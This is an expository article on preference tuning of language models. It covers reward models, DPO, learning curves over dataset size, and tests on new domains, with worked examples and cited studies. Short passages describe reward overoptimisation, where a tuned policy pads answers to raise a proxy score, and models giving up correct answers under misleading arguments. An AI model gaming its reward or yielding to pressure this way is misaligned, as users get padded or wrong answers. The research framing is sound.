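# How preference-tuned language models generalise when preference data are scarce or abundant

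## What preference tuning learns, and what counts as scarce or abundant data

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, label the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model so that answers of the better kind become more likely. Before this stage, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and it has usually also learned to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a model behaves before either kind of tuning. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had both kinds of tuning, answers in two sentences.

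Comparisons are attractive because they are easy for raters to make. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a person who could not write the ideal answer can often still tell which of two is safer or more helpful. But each comparison carries little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A rater compared two answers to a question about who the South African president is. One was just "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred the other, which named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source.

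The second answer is more up to date, but it is also much longer and more cautious. Any of these differences could explain the label, and this pair alone cannot show which one does. A model tuned on thousands of similar pairs might learn to favour accuracy or length. The difference would show only on new prompts where the accurate answer is the shorter one. The size of a preference dataset therefore matters mostly because it affects whether the data contain enough cases to distinguish between such explanations.

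### The pair through a reward model

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build one, which is to replace a language model's last layer with a layer that outputs a single number.

Training then needs a rule for turning two scores into the probability that a rater picks one answer over the other. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

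$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $r$ the score. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

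Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers hypothetical scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater picks Ramaphosa is 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the rater picks Ramaphosa and 1.17 if the rater picks Zuma.

Training widens the gap, and with a single label the loss has no minimum. It is 0.13 at a gap of 2, below 0.01 at a gap of 5, and keeps falling as the gap grows. More labels can give the loss a minimum. If 100 people judged this pair and 69 of them chose Ramaphosa, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of $\log(69/31)$, which is 0.8.

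The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves it unchanged, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. A score of 1.2 on one prompt therefore can't be compared with a score of 1.2 on another.

Next the reward model stands in for the rater. Developers tune the policy, which is the language model itself seen as a probability distribution over answers, to maximise

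$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected score. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which tuning starts. KL divergence measures the move. To compute it, draw answers from the policy, take for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of a nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging it: the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate,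 and it prevents a collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose our two answers are the only ones possible, and the reference model gives Ramaphosa 0.3 and Zuma 0.7. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the reward gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds by about 5 and raises Ramaphosa to 0.68, at a distance of 0.31 nats from the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same gap, based on the same evidence from raters, raises Ramaphosa above 0.999, at a distance of 1.2 nats.

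Real models have too many possible answers for anyone to compute this directly, so developers approximate it with a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples answers, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy in small steps.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. Wang and colleagues drew 256 answers per prompt in one experiment and 64 in another, while Rafailov and colleagues saw the benefit level off at 128 on a dialogue task. The method takes a lot of compute because every query requires N answers. Lambert notes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that it diverges far less from the reference model, measured by KL, than reinforcement learning does.

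### The same pair through DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and ran it backwards. If the best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward, then the policy already determines the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term comes from the rescaling. It would be hopeless to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Bradley-Terry needs nothing except that difference. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

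$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each term inside the brackets, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference model, is an implicit reward. It is positive if tuning has made the answer more likely and negative if tuning has made it less likely.

In the example with two answers, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the policy equals the reference model before tuning. Both implicit rewards are therefore zero and the loss is 0.693, the same as for a coin flip, even though the reference model favoured Zuma. Partway through tuning, when the probability of Ramaphosa is 0.4 and that of Zuma is 0.6, the implicit rewards are 0.14 and −0.08 and the loss has dropped to 0.59. When the probability of Ramaphosa reaches 0.68, the implicit rewards are 0.41 and −0.39. The gap between them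 is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. These figures and the resulting policy are the same as on the first route.

DPO weights each update by how badly the implicit rewards order the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.31 at a reward gap of 0.8, and it never reaches zero, so with enough training on this one label, the policy would keep moving towards certainty.

The toy example also leaves out the many other answers that a real model could give. The DPO loss has no term for those answers. It falls if the Ramaphosa answer becomes more likely, but it also falls if both answers become less likely and the Zuma answer's probability drops by a larger factor. The probability they lose then goes to answers that no rater has looked at. A reward model does score such answers during tuning, but its scores are extrapolations when the answers are unlike those in its training pairs.

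### Four things to count

People usually describe a preference dataset with one number. At least four are worth having.

The first measure of data quantity is the number of pairs, since the loss is an average over pairs. The second is the number of distinct prompts, which better indicates how many kinds of situation the data contain. These two numbers can differ a lot. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained their reward models on about 33,000 prompts. They had removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and capped each user at 200. Without such steps, a few frequent users who each reuse a template could fill a dataset with near-copies.

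The number of preference pairs in a dataset depends on how many pairs each prompt yields. A labeller who ranks four answers to one prompt produces six pairs, so 33,000 prompts would give 198,000 pairs. The six pairs are not independent evidence, because if the ranking runs A, B, C, D, the three comparisons between neighbours already imply the other three. Wang and colleagues formed only two pairs per question from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each question, and used no answer twice. Their roughly 100,000 pairs therefore come from about half as many questions.

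The last count is the number of prompts without labels. PPO trains the policy on these prompts, using the reward model to score its responses. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 of them. Standard DPO does not use them, a difference Rafailov and colleagues mention when they compare the two methods on summarisation. Unlabelled prompts add no information about what people prefer, but they let the policy learn from the reward model's guesses in a wider range of situations. This helps only to the extent that the guesses are good.

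### Where scarcity ends

There is no agreed cut-off between scarce and abundant preference data. A team that labels its own comparisons for a narrow purpose may have a few hundred pairs. HelpSteer2, produced by trained annotators following written guidelines, has about 7,000. The version of UltraFeedback that Wang and colleagues prepared has 100,000, and a collection from the RLHFlow project has 800,000. Wang and colleagues also gathered 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, by pairing answers to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as preferred.

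These five datasets differ in kind as well as size. StackExchange has 2,000 times as many labels as HelpSteer2, but they come from users voting in passing rather than from careful annotators. A fixed threshold between scarce and abundant data, say 50,000 pairs, would ignore this difference and the difficulty of the task.

It is more useful to define scarcity and abundance by the effect of adding data. Data are scarce if doubling them would still clearly lower error on unseen pairs, and abundant if it would not. A doubling is a better measure than a fixed increase because 1,000 extra pairs are a large addition to 7,000 but a trivial one to 800,000. The improvement must be clear because error is estimated from a finite test set. If a model ranks about 70% of 500 test pairs correctly, the standard error from sampling is two percentage points, so a one-point gain after a doubling is not enough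 evidence that the data are scarce.

By this definition, the same amount of data can be scarce for one task and abundant for another. In the StackExchange experiment, more data kept improving the detection of deliberately flawed answers but did not improve agreement with subjective preferences. A large dataset can also contain little data for a particular task. In the InstructGPT reward-model data, 45.6% of the prompts submitted by users asked for open-ended generation and 1.9% asked the model to extract information from a text. If those shares hold for all 33,000 prompts, about 15,000 ask for open-ended generation and only about 630 ask for extraction, which is a small dataset for someone who wants a good extraction tool.

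A model can have abundant data, as the term is used here, and still make many errors. For example, if a model gets 30% of unseen pairs wrong and would still get 30% wrong with twice the data, its data are abundant.

### Names for the errors

The distinction between scarce and abundant data corresponds to a distinction between two sources of error. One is estimation error, the error in the learned preference that more labels of the same kind would reduce. For example, the reward gap should be 0.8 for the pair on which 69% of people favour Ramaphosa. If only ten people are asked, there is about a one in nine chance that exactly nine will favour him, which would give a fitted gap of 2.2.

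Systematic error comes from the labels or the class of models, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove it. If raters tend to choose the longer answer whatever it contains, a million more of their labels will only give a more precise estimate of that habit. Approximation error, which Lambert lists following the researcher John Schulman, is also systematic, because the reward model cannot fit people's preferences however many it trains on.

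Overfitting means doing better on the training pairs while doing worse on unseen pairs of the same kind. Models this large overfit easily. Liu and colleagues treat a simple reward model as a logistic regression on the features that a language model computes, and LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features. With a few hundred training pairs, such a regression can usually reproduce every label, including the incorrect ones.

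Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall. The proxy reward is the learned score that tuning maximises, and the gold reward is the standard an experiment treats as the truth, often a larger reward model that stands in for people. Overoptimisation can happen even when the reward model does well on unseen preference pairs. For example, a policy tuned against a reward model that favours detail may at first give fuller answers and later padded ones, while the proxy score keeps rising. Lambert regards overoptimisation as a fault of measurement rather than generalisation, whereas Zhao treats it as a kind of distribution shift.

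Coverage is the extent to which the pairs include the prompts the tuned model will meet and the answers it will produce. It applies to answers as much as to prompts. Zhao warns that if every rejected answer in a dataset is obviously bad, the pairs may teach a model about format and refusals but not about subtle untruths. Doubling the number of such pairs would not fix this.

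## Measuring the effect of dataset size

Whether preference data are scarce depends on how much doubling the dataset would improve the model. A team can estimate this without collecting more data by training copies of the same model on increasingly large portions of its existing dataset, testing each copy on the same unseen pairs, and plotting error against dataset size. This plot is called a learning curve. If error is still falling between half the data and all of it, doubling the dataset will probably lower it further.

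### Building the curve

A team with 20,000 preference pairs, two for each of 10,000 prompts, might set aside 1,000 prompts for the final test and 1,000 for validation, which here means deciding when to stop training. It could then shuffle the other 8,000 prompts and train on the first 500, then on the first 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, so the training sets grow from 1,000 to 16,000 pairs.

Each set contains all the smaller ones. If the team drew every set afresh, the model with 8,000 pairs might do worse than the one with 4,000 just because its prompts happened to be less useful. Nesting the sets doesn't remove that kind of luck, but it means the difference between one model and the next comes mainly from the pairs the team added.

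The data have to be split by prompt, so that all pairs for a given prompt fall on the same side. If the training set contains A over B and B over C for one prompt, A over C follows from them, so testing on that pair wouldn't measure generalisation. Splitting by pair would also distort the curve of accuracy against dataset size. As the training set grows, more test pairs share a prompt with a training pair, so accuracy would rise even if the model learned nothing that carries over to new prompts. Near-identical prompts cause the same leak, so they also belong on the same side of the split.

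Deciding how long to train each version is harder. With batches of 64 pairs, one epoch (a full pass over the training set) takes 16 updates on 1,000 pairs and 250 on 16,000. If every version gets one epoch, those trained on small datasets may do badly only because they had too few updates. If every version gets 250 updates, the model goes through the smallest dataset 16 times and may memorise it.

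In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, in one pass and with 600 comparisons per update. The model therefore received one update on the smallest set and 500 on the largest, so the low end of their curve reflects too little training as well as too little data. In earlier experiments on overoptimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton controlled for this by repeating epochs.

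Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on datasets of different sizes, training for at least two epochs on each and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss on validation pairs from the same source. This is a reasonable compromise because it compares the best checkpoint for each size. The validation pairs must be separate from the test pairs, because choosing the best of many checkpoints on the test set inflates the score.

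Saving checkpoints during a single pass over all the data gives a curve of performance against dataset size, and takes less compute than training a separate model at each size. This works only if the learning rate stays constant, because a schedule that lowers the rate towards the end gives the last checkpoint an advantage unrelated to the amount of data.

Each point on the curve also needs runs with several seeds. The seed sets the score layer's random starting values and the order of the batches. The team should reshuffle the prompts with every seed too, so that one lucky ordering doesn't affect every point.

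The curve so far varies the number of prompts, with two pairs for each. A second curve should keep the prompts fixed and add pairs to each. The cleanest comparison holds the total number of pairs fixed, for example 8,000 pairs from 8,000 prompts against 8,000 pairs from 4,000 prompts. If the dataset with more prompts gives better results, the next labelling budget should go on new prompts. The number of pairs per prompt also matters when reading other people's curves. Aouad and colleagues used 300 pairs per prompt, so their 300,000 pairs cover only 1,000 prompts, an eighth of the number the team in the example trains on.

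### How large a gain the test can detect

For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent test pairs, the standard error from sampling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a reward model scores 70% on 2,000 test pairs, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, which is about as large as the gain from many doublings of the training dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues that doubling a summarisation dataset raised reward-model accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, up to 65,000 examples.

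The team tests every version on the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise because two versions mostly get the same pairs right. Only the pairs on which exactly one version is right affect the comparison. Suppose there are 200 such pairs among the 2,000 test pairs, and the model trained on 16,000 pairs is right on 111 of them while the model trained on 8,000 is right on 89. The first model is then 1.1 points more accurate, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{200}/2000$, or 0.7 points. With a separate test set for each model, the standard error would be 1.4 points. Even with the shared test set, the gain is only about one and a half standard errors above zero. The team would need about 3,300 test pairs to bring it to two.

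If a model that misjudges one of two pairs that share a prompt tends to misjudge the other as well, 2,000 pairs carry less information than 2,000 independent pairs would. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two, they are equivalent to about 1,540 independent pairs, and the standard error of the accuracy rises to 1.2 points. Resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs gives a standard error that accounts for this correlation. Aouad and colleagues tested on more than a million answers, but these were answers to 128 prompts, and the number of prompts limits how well their averages carry over to new ones.

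More seeds don't help here, because every seed meets the same test pairs. They only average out luck in training.

The whole curve is more informative than its last step. A steady gain of 1.1 points per doubling adds up to 4.4 points between 1,000 and 16,000 pairs, which is about three standard errors even in an unpaired comparison. The team can fit a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of size and check whether the last point falls below it. One low point is weak evidence of a plateau, but a second after the next round of labelling would be much stronger evidence.

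Policies are harder to measure than reward models. The usual measure is win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned policy's answer to a baseline answer. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±4.4 points. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 2,400 prompts, and neither interval accounts for the judge's mistakes. A DPO model can also be scored on held-out preference pairs by how often it gives the preferred answer the higher implicit reward. This takes little compute, but a model that ranks existing answers well can still write poor ones.

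### Reward models on four public datasets

Shen and colleagues plotted learning curves for four datasets of roughly 30,000 to 200,000 preference pairs: Anthropic's HH-RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness, UltraFeedback, user votes from Chatbot Arena, and SafeRLHF. Their reward models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose slowly as the amount of training data grew. SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling of the data, depending on the model. It was also the least redundant of the four datasets. A reward model needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of its final accuracy, but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF.

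The 95% mark makes small subsets look better than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model trained on the full dataset gets 70% of pairs right, 95% of that is 66.5%. The 3.5-point shortfall is more than a sixth of the 20-point gain over guessing.

The curves looked different on RewardBench, a public test for reward models with separate categories for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. More data often did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback led on chat at every size, SafeRLHF on safety and HH-RLHF on reasoning. Shen and colleagues also report that 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs beat 140,000 HH-RLHF pairs. That can't be true of reasoning, where HH-RLHF led throughout, but elsewhere fourteen times as many pairs did not make up for a poorer match with the test. They don't report how many seeds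 or epochs they used, so the small dips in their curves may be noise.

Shen and colleagues also tested how much the labels matter by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. With 30% of labels swapped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. They call all four datasets fairly robust, but taking these figures at face value would be too generous because they have the same problem as the 95% mark.

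If the best accuracy were 70%, the 50% accuracy of random guessing would be 71% of the best. The lowest figure, for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, would then correspond to an accuracy of 55%, with about three quarters of the gain over guessing lost. The highest would correspond to 67%, with about a sixth of the gain lost.

Random label swaps can leave the ranking unchanged because they weaken every preference without reversing it. If a share $p$ of raters would choose an answer, then after swapping 30% of labels the share becomes $0.3 + 0.4p$. A preference of 90% becomes 66%, which is still above one half. Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they swapped more labels. For closely matched answers, a label from a dataset with 30% of its labels swapped carries about 0.4², or 16%, of the information in a clean one, so a team would need roughly six times as many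 labels for the same precision.

Accuracy hides much of the effect of dataset size, because a pair counts as correct whether the model gives the preferred response a probability of 51% or 99%. The loss differs between these cases, so it is worth plotting next to the accuracy.

### How fast the gain shrinks

Reward models are used to pick better answers or to train models to produce them, and pairwise accuracy measures this only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues measured it more directly, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply both the labels and the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on the labels and used them to choose the best of N answers, with N up to 8,192. For each training set size, they recorded the largest gain in gold reward at any N.

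With reward models of 0.6 billion parameters, the gain closely followed

$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve explained 99.2% of the variance across ten training sizes. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a square root of $M$ 80.3% and a straight line 57.1%. The data clearly rule out the last two, but at this model size they can't separate the first two. With larger reward models and noiseless labels, the tests favoured the square root of the logarithm.

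For planning, it matters little whether the curve follows a logarithm or the square root of a logarithm. Under the logarithm, every doubling of the data adds the same amount. Under the square root, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters of what going from 600 to 1,200 added. Neither curve ever becomes flat. If real preference data behave like this, no natural boundary separates scarce from abundant data, and a team has to decide when doubling the data again is no longer worth it.

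The experiment's conditions were more favourable than those in practice in two ways. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best N for each model, but a real team has no gold reward. Their labels also came from a model that applied one consistent standard. In a second version, they drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The curve kept its general shape, though the fit was looser. These errors occur mostly in pairs with nearly equal rewards, so they are less harmful than the uniform swaps that Shen and colleagues made.

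### Starting from forum votes

A learning curve also depends on where the model starts. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary language-model training and fine-tuning on human comparisons. It used millions of pairs that nobody had labelled for the purpose: StackExchange answers and Reddit comments with different scores, and Wikipedia text before and after editors reverted suspected vandalism.

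They then fine-tuned on seven smaller datasets covering summaries, common-sense inference and moral judgements. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters and did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

Surprisingly, the pretraining worked better without the original rankings. Askell and colleagues replaced each ranked pair with two easier comparisons. In one, the better answer tagged "good" was preferred to the same answer tagged "bad". In the other, the worse answer tagged "bad" was preferred to the same answer tagged "good". Compared with pretraining on the original rankings, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by an average of 5% at 500 pairs and 2% at 5,000. Their explanation is that a detailed ranking of forum posts can conflict with the ranking the later task needs, so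 fine-tuning has to undo part of it.

Wang and colleagues first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 preference pairs from each of three forums, so dataset size can't explain the differences in score. The StackExchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. A model trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%.

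They then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs, in a single pass, and followed the loss on three kinds of test:

- **Adversarial tests** contain answers with deliberate flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written reply to a different question. Loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- **Objective tests** have a checkable right answer, for instance in mathematics or code. Loss fell across the board only for the 72B model. The 7B model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the 1.5B model improved on none.
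- **Subjective tests** record the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4. Loss soon levelled off or rose, whatever the model size.

Answer length is part of the reason. Wang and colleagues split their validation pairs by whether the preferred answer was the longer or the shorter one. Early in training, the model got 82% of pairs right when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed about level on the longer-preferred pairs and rose with the logarithm of the training size on the shorter-preferred ones. Most of the later data therefore went into correcting an early reliance on length, which would do little to raise scores on a test whose judges like long answers. Controlling for length and formatting made the 72B model look better than the 7B model on most subjective tests, but it didn't produce a trend with data size, so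 style is not the whole explanation.

The amount of preference data that gives the best score can differ between tests, even when both use a language model as judge. When the 72B reward model picked the best of 256 answers, scores on Alpaca Eval peaked at 600,000 training pairs, whereas scores on Arena Hard kept improving up to 10 million. Conciseness is a criterion in the judge's instructions for Arena Hard but not for Alpaca Eval.

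Finally, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without the forum stage on the three smaller datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the 72B models without the forum stage, then with it.

| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems (PPE) | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
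| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (PPE) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

On most of these tests, the forum stage helped most with 7,000 pairs and least with 800,000. The 72B model trained with the forum stage and 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs beat the 72B model trained on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs without the forum stage on 16 of the 18 reward-model tests. A team with a few thousand comparisons may gain more from a better starting model than from ten times as many comparisons.

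The three datasets differ in more than size, however, so the columns do not form a learning curve. The last row shows how much these other differences matter, because the largest dataset gives by far the worst result on harmlessness. Score differences of less than a point could easily be noise.

These results are also a reason not to measure the curve on a small model to save money. Shen and colleagues found that doubling the data helped their 7B models less than their smaller ones, at least on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On Wang and colleagues' objective tests, only the largest model improved consistently with more data. A small model could therefore overstate or understate how much a larger model would gain from more data, depending on the test.

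### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared adding questions with adding solutions per question, at equal total numbers of solutions. They had 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. In one series they kept all the questions and increased the solutions from 5 to 40 per question. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions, starting from an eighth of them (1,375). Both series begin at 55,000 solutions.

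Hou and colleagues compared reward models trained on datasets of the same size and found that the model trained on more questions, with fewer solutions to each, always did better. They tested the models by having them choose among 4 or 64 solutions to unseen problems, and the advantage was larger with 64. Adding more solutions per question also helped, but less than adding questions. The likely reason is that the fortieth solution to a question tends to repeat mistakes already present in earlier ones. The training labels marked each solution as right or wrong, so these were not strictly preference pairs, but the same reasoning applies to pairs.

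Hou and colleagues also varied the amount of unlabelled data for PPO. They drew 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers per prompt and enlarged the batches in proportion to keep the number of updates constant. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 4 answers. With a 9B reward model, the average score over five benchmarks was 50.7 before PPO, 52.3 with 4 answers per prompt and 53.0 with 16. With a 32B reward model, it was 53.5 with 4 answers and 53.6 with 16. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, using 16 answers made the policy noticeably worse.

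Adding prompts also had a limited effect. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and tested the policy at intervals during training. Mathematics and coding scores rose quickly at first and then barely changed, while the reward kept rising. The scores came from checkpoints of continuing runs, so the later ones reflect longer optimisation as well as more prompts. They still show that a rising training reward is not evidence that more prompts help.

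### Size sweeps for DPO

Sweeps for DPO have covered a narrower range. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs and tested it on SysBench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations with several constraints on each answer. The model met every constraint in 66.7%, 67.6% and 66.8% of turns, respectively. The standard error is about 0.9 points even if all 2,500 turns are independent, so the three results are indistinguishable.

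Huang and colleagues conclude that 5,000 preference pairs were sufficient, but they built the larger sets by drawing more answers to the same prompts. Their curve therefore measures the effect of adding pairs per prompt, and does not show whether 15,000 pairs on new prompts would have helped.

Rewriting the preference pairs helped more than adding more of them. Huang and colleagues rewrite each instruction so that the preferred answer satisfies all of it. If that answer exceeded a 200-word limit, for example, they change the limit to a minimum of 200 words. With 5,000 such pairs, the model met every constraint in 70.9% of cases, four percentage points more than DPO with 20,000 ordinary pairs. The rate was also higher when the two answers in each pair differed on two constraints (70.3%) than when they differed on one (67.7%), with 5,000 rewritten pairs in each set.

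Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found a case where more DPO data both helped and harmed. Their model, also Llama 3.1 8B, answered multiple-choice questions, and a simulated user then argued against its answer for three turns. On safety questions, the untuned model gave up 94% of its correct answers under misleading arguments and accepted 72% of valid corrections.

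Tan and colleagues first built pairs that rewarded only resistance to misleading arguments. After training on all of them, the model gave up fewer than 1% of its correct answers, but it also accepted only 1% of valid corrections. When they added pairs that rewarded accepting valid corrections, the model gave up 14% of its correct answers and accepted 70% of valid corrections. When they varied the dataset size using the resistance pairs alone, more data kept improving resistance but kept reducing openness to correction. With both kinds of pair, resistance improved more gradually and openness held up much better. If they had measured only resistance, adding more resistance pairs would have looked like an improvement.

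## Testing on new prompts and new domains

A team can use a learning curve on held-out pairs to estimate how more data of the same kind would affect performance on similar prompts. But users will send other kinds of prompts, and the tuned model will write answers that no rater has compared. To measure how well the learned preference generalises, a team needs several test sets that differ increasingly from the training data.

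### Four test sets

The test closest to the training data uses new pairs on prompts the model has already seen. The team in the earlier example has 20,000 pairs, two for each of 10,000 prompts. For 1,000 of these prompts, it could train on one pair and hold back the other, as long as the two pairs share no answer. If accuracy is much lower on the held-back pairs than on the training pairs, the model has memorised particular answers or labels. A high score on the held-back pairs is only weak evidence that the model will do well on other prompts. The training pair may have taught the model that Cyril Ramaphosa is the right answer to the question about South Africa's president, which is enough to get the held-back pair right.

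New prompts from the same source are a step further from the training data. The 1,000 prompts that the team set aside for its final test are an example. If the model does worse on new prompts than on known ones, part of what it learned applies only to prompts it has seen. The cause may be the training method or too little variety in the training prompts, and we can't tell which from the drop alone.

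Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, separated the two explanations for supervised fine-tuning on puzzles. They trained models on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, using prompts that always named the moves up, down, left and right. When the test prompts replaced these words with the numbers 1 to 4, the success rate usually rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero. When the researchers kept these test prompts but accepted the old words as correct, the success rate came close to its level on the training prompts. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed during training. Using random words for the moves in each training example largely fixed this without changing the training method.

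The next test takes prompts from another domain. Researchers often pair it with a same-source test. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, tests on 2,000 held-out pairs from MultiPref, its training dataset, and on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. The prompts, the answers and the raters' standards may all differ between the two tests, and any of these differences can lower a reward model's accuracy. If raters in the new domain prefer short answers and the original raters preferred long ones, a reward model can fail the new test even if it applies the original standard perfectly.

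The last test uses answers from the tuned policy. The team samples two answers to each test prompt, asks raters which is better, and measures how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Mistakes on these answers do the most harm because tuning has pushed the policy towards answers with a high proxy reward. Accuracy may fall even if the reward model is sound, because two answers from one policy tend to be alike and hard to rank. As a control, the team can ask the same raters to compare pairs drawn from the reference model for the same prompts. If raters agree with each other equally often on both kinds of pair but the reward model is less accurate on the tuned policy's answers, the reward model is probably at fault. The team has to label a new set after each round of tuning, since the policy's answers change.

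A drop in accuracy on a new domain is harder to measure than a gain from extra data, because the same-source and new-domain scores come from different pairs and their sampling errors combine. Suppose a reward model gets 72% of 2,000 same-source pairs right and 66% of 500 pairs from another domain. The drop is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.6 points.

### How much of a drop comes from failed transfer

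A model can score lower in a new domain only because the new test is harder. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect separately in a study of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. This set-up stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and split the training data of each in half. They trained a small reward model, with 1 billion parameters for Llama or 1.7 billion for Qwen, on the original labels in one half, then used it to label the other half. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those weak labels and, for comparison, other 8-billion-parameter models on original labels. They tested each model on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category.

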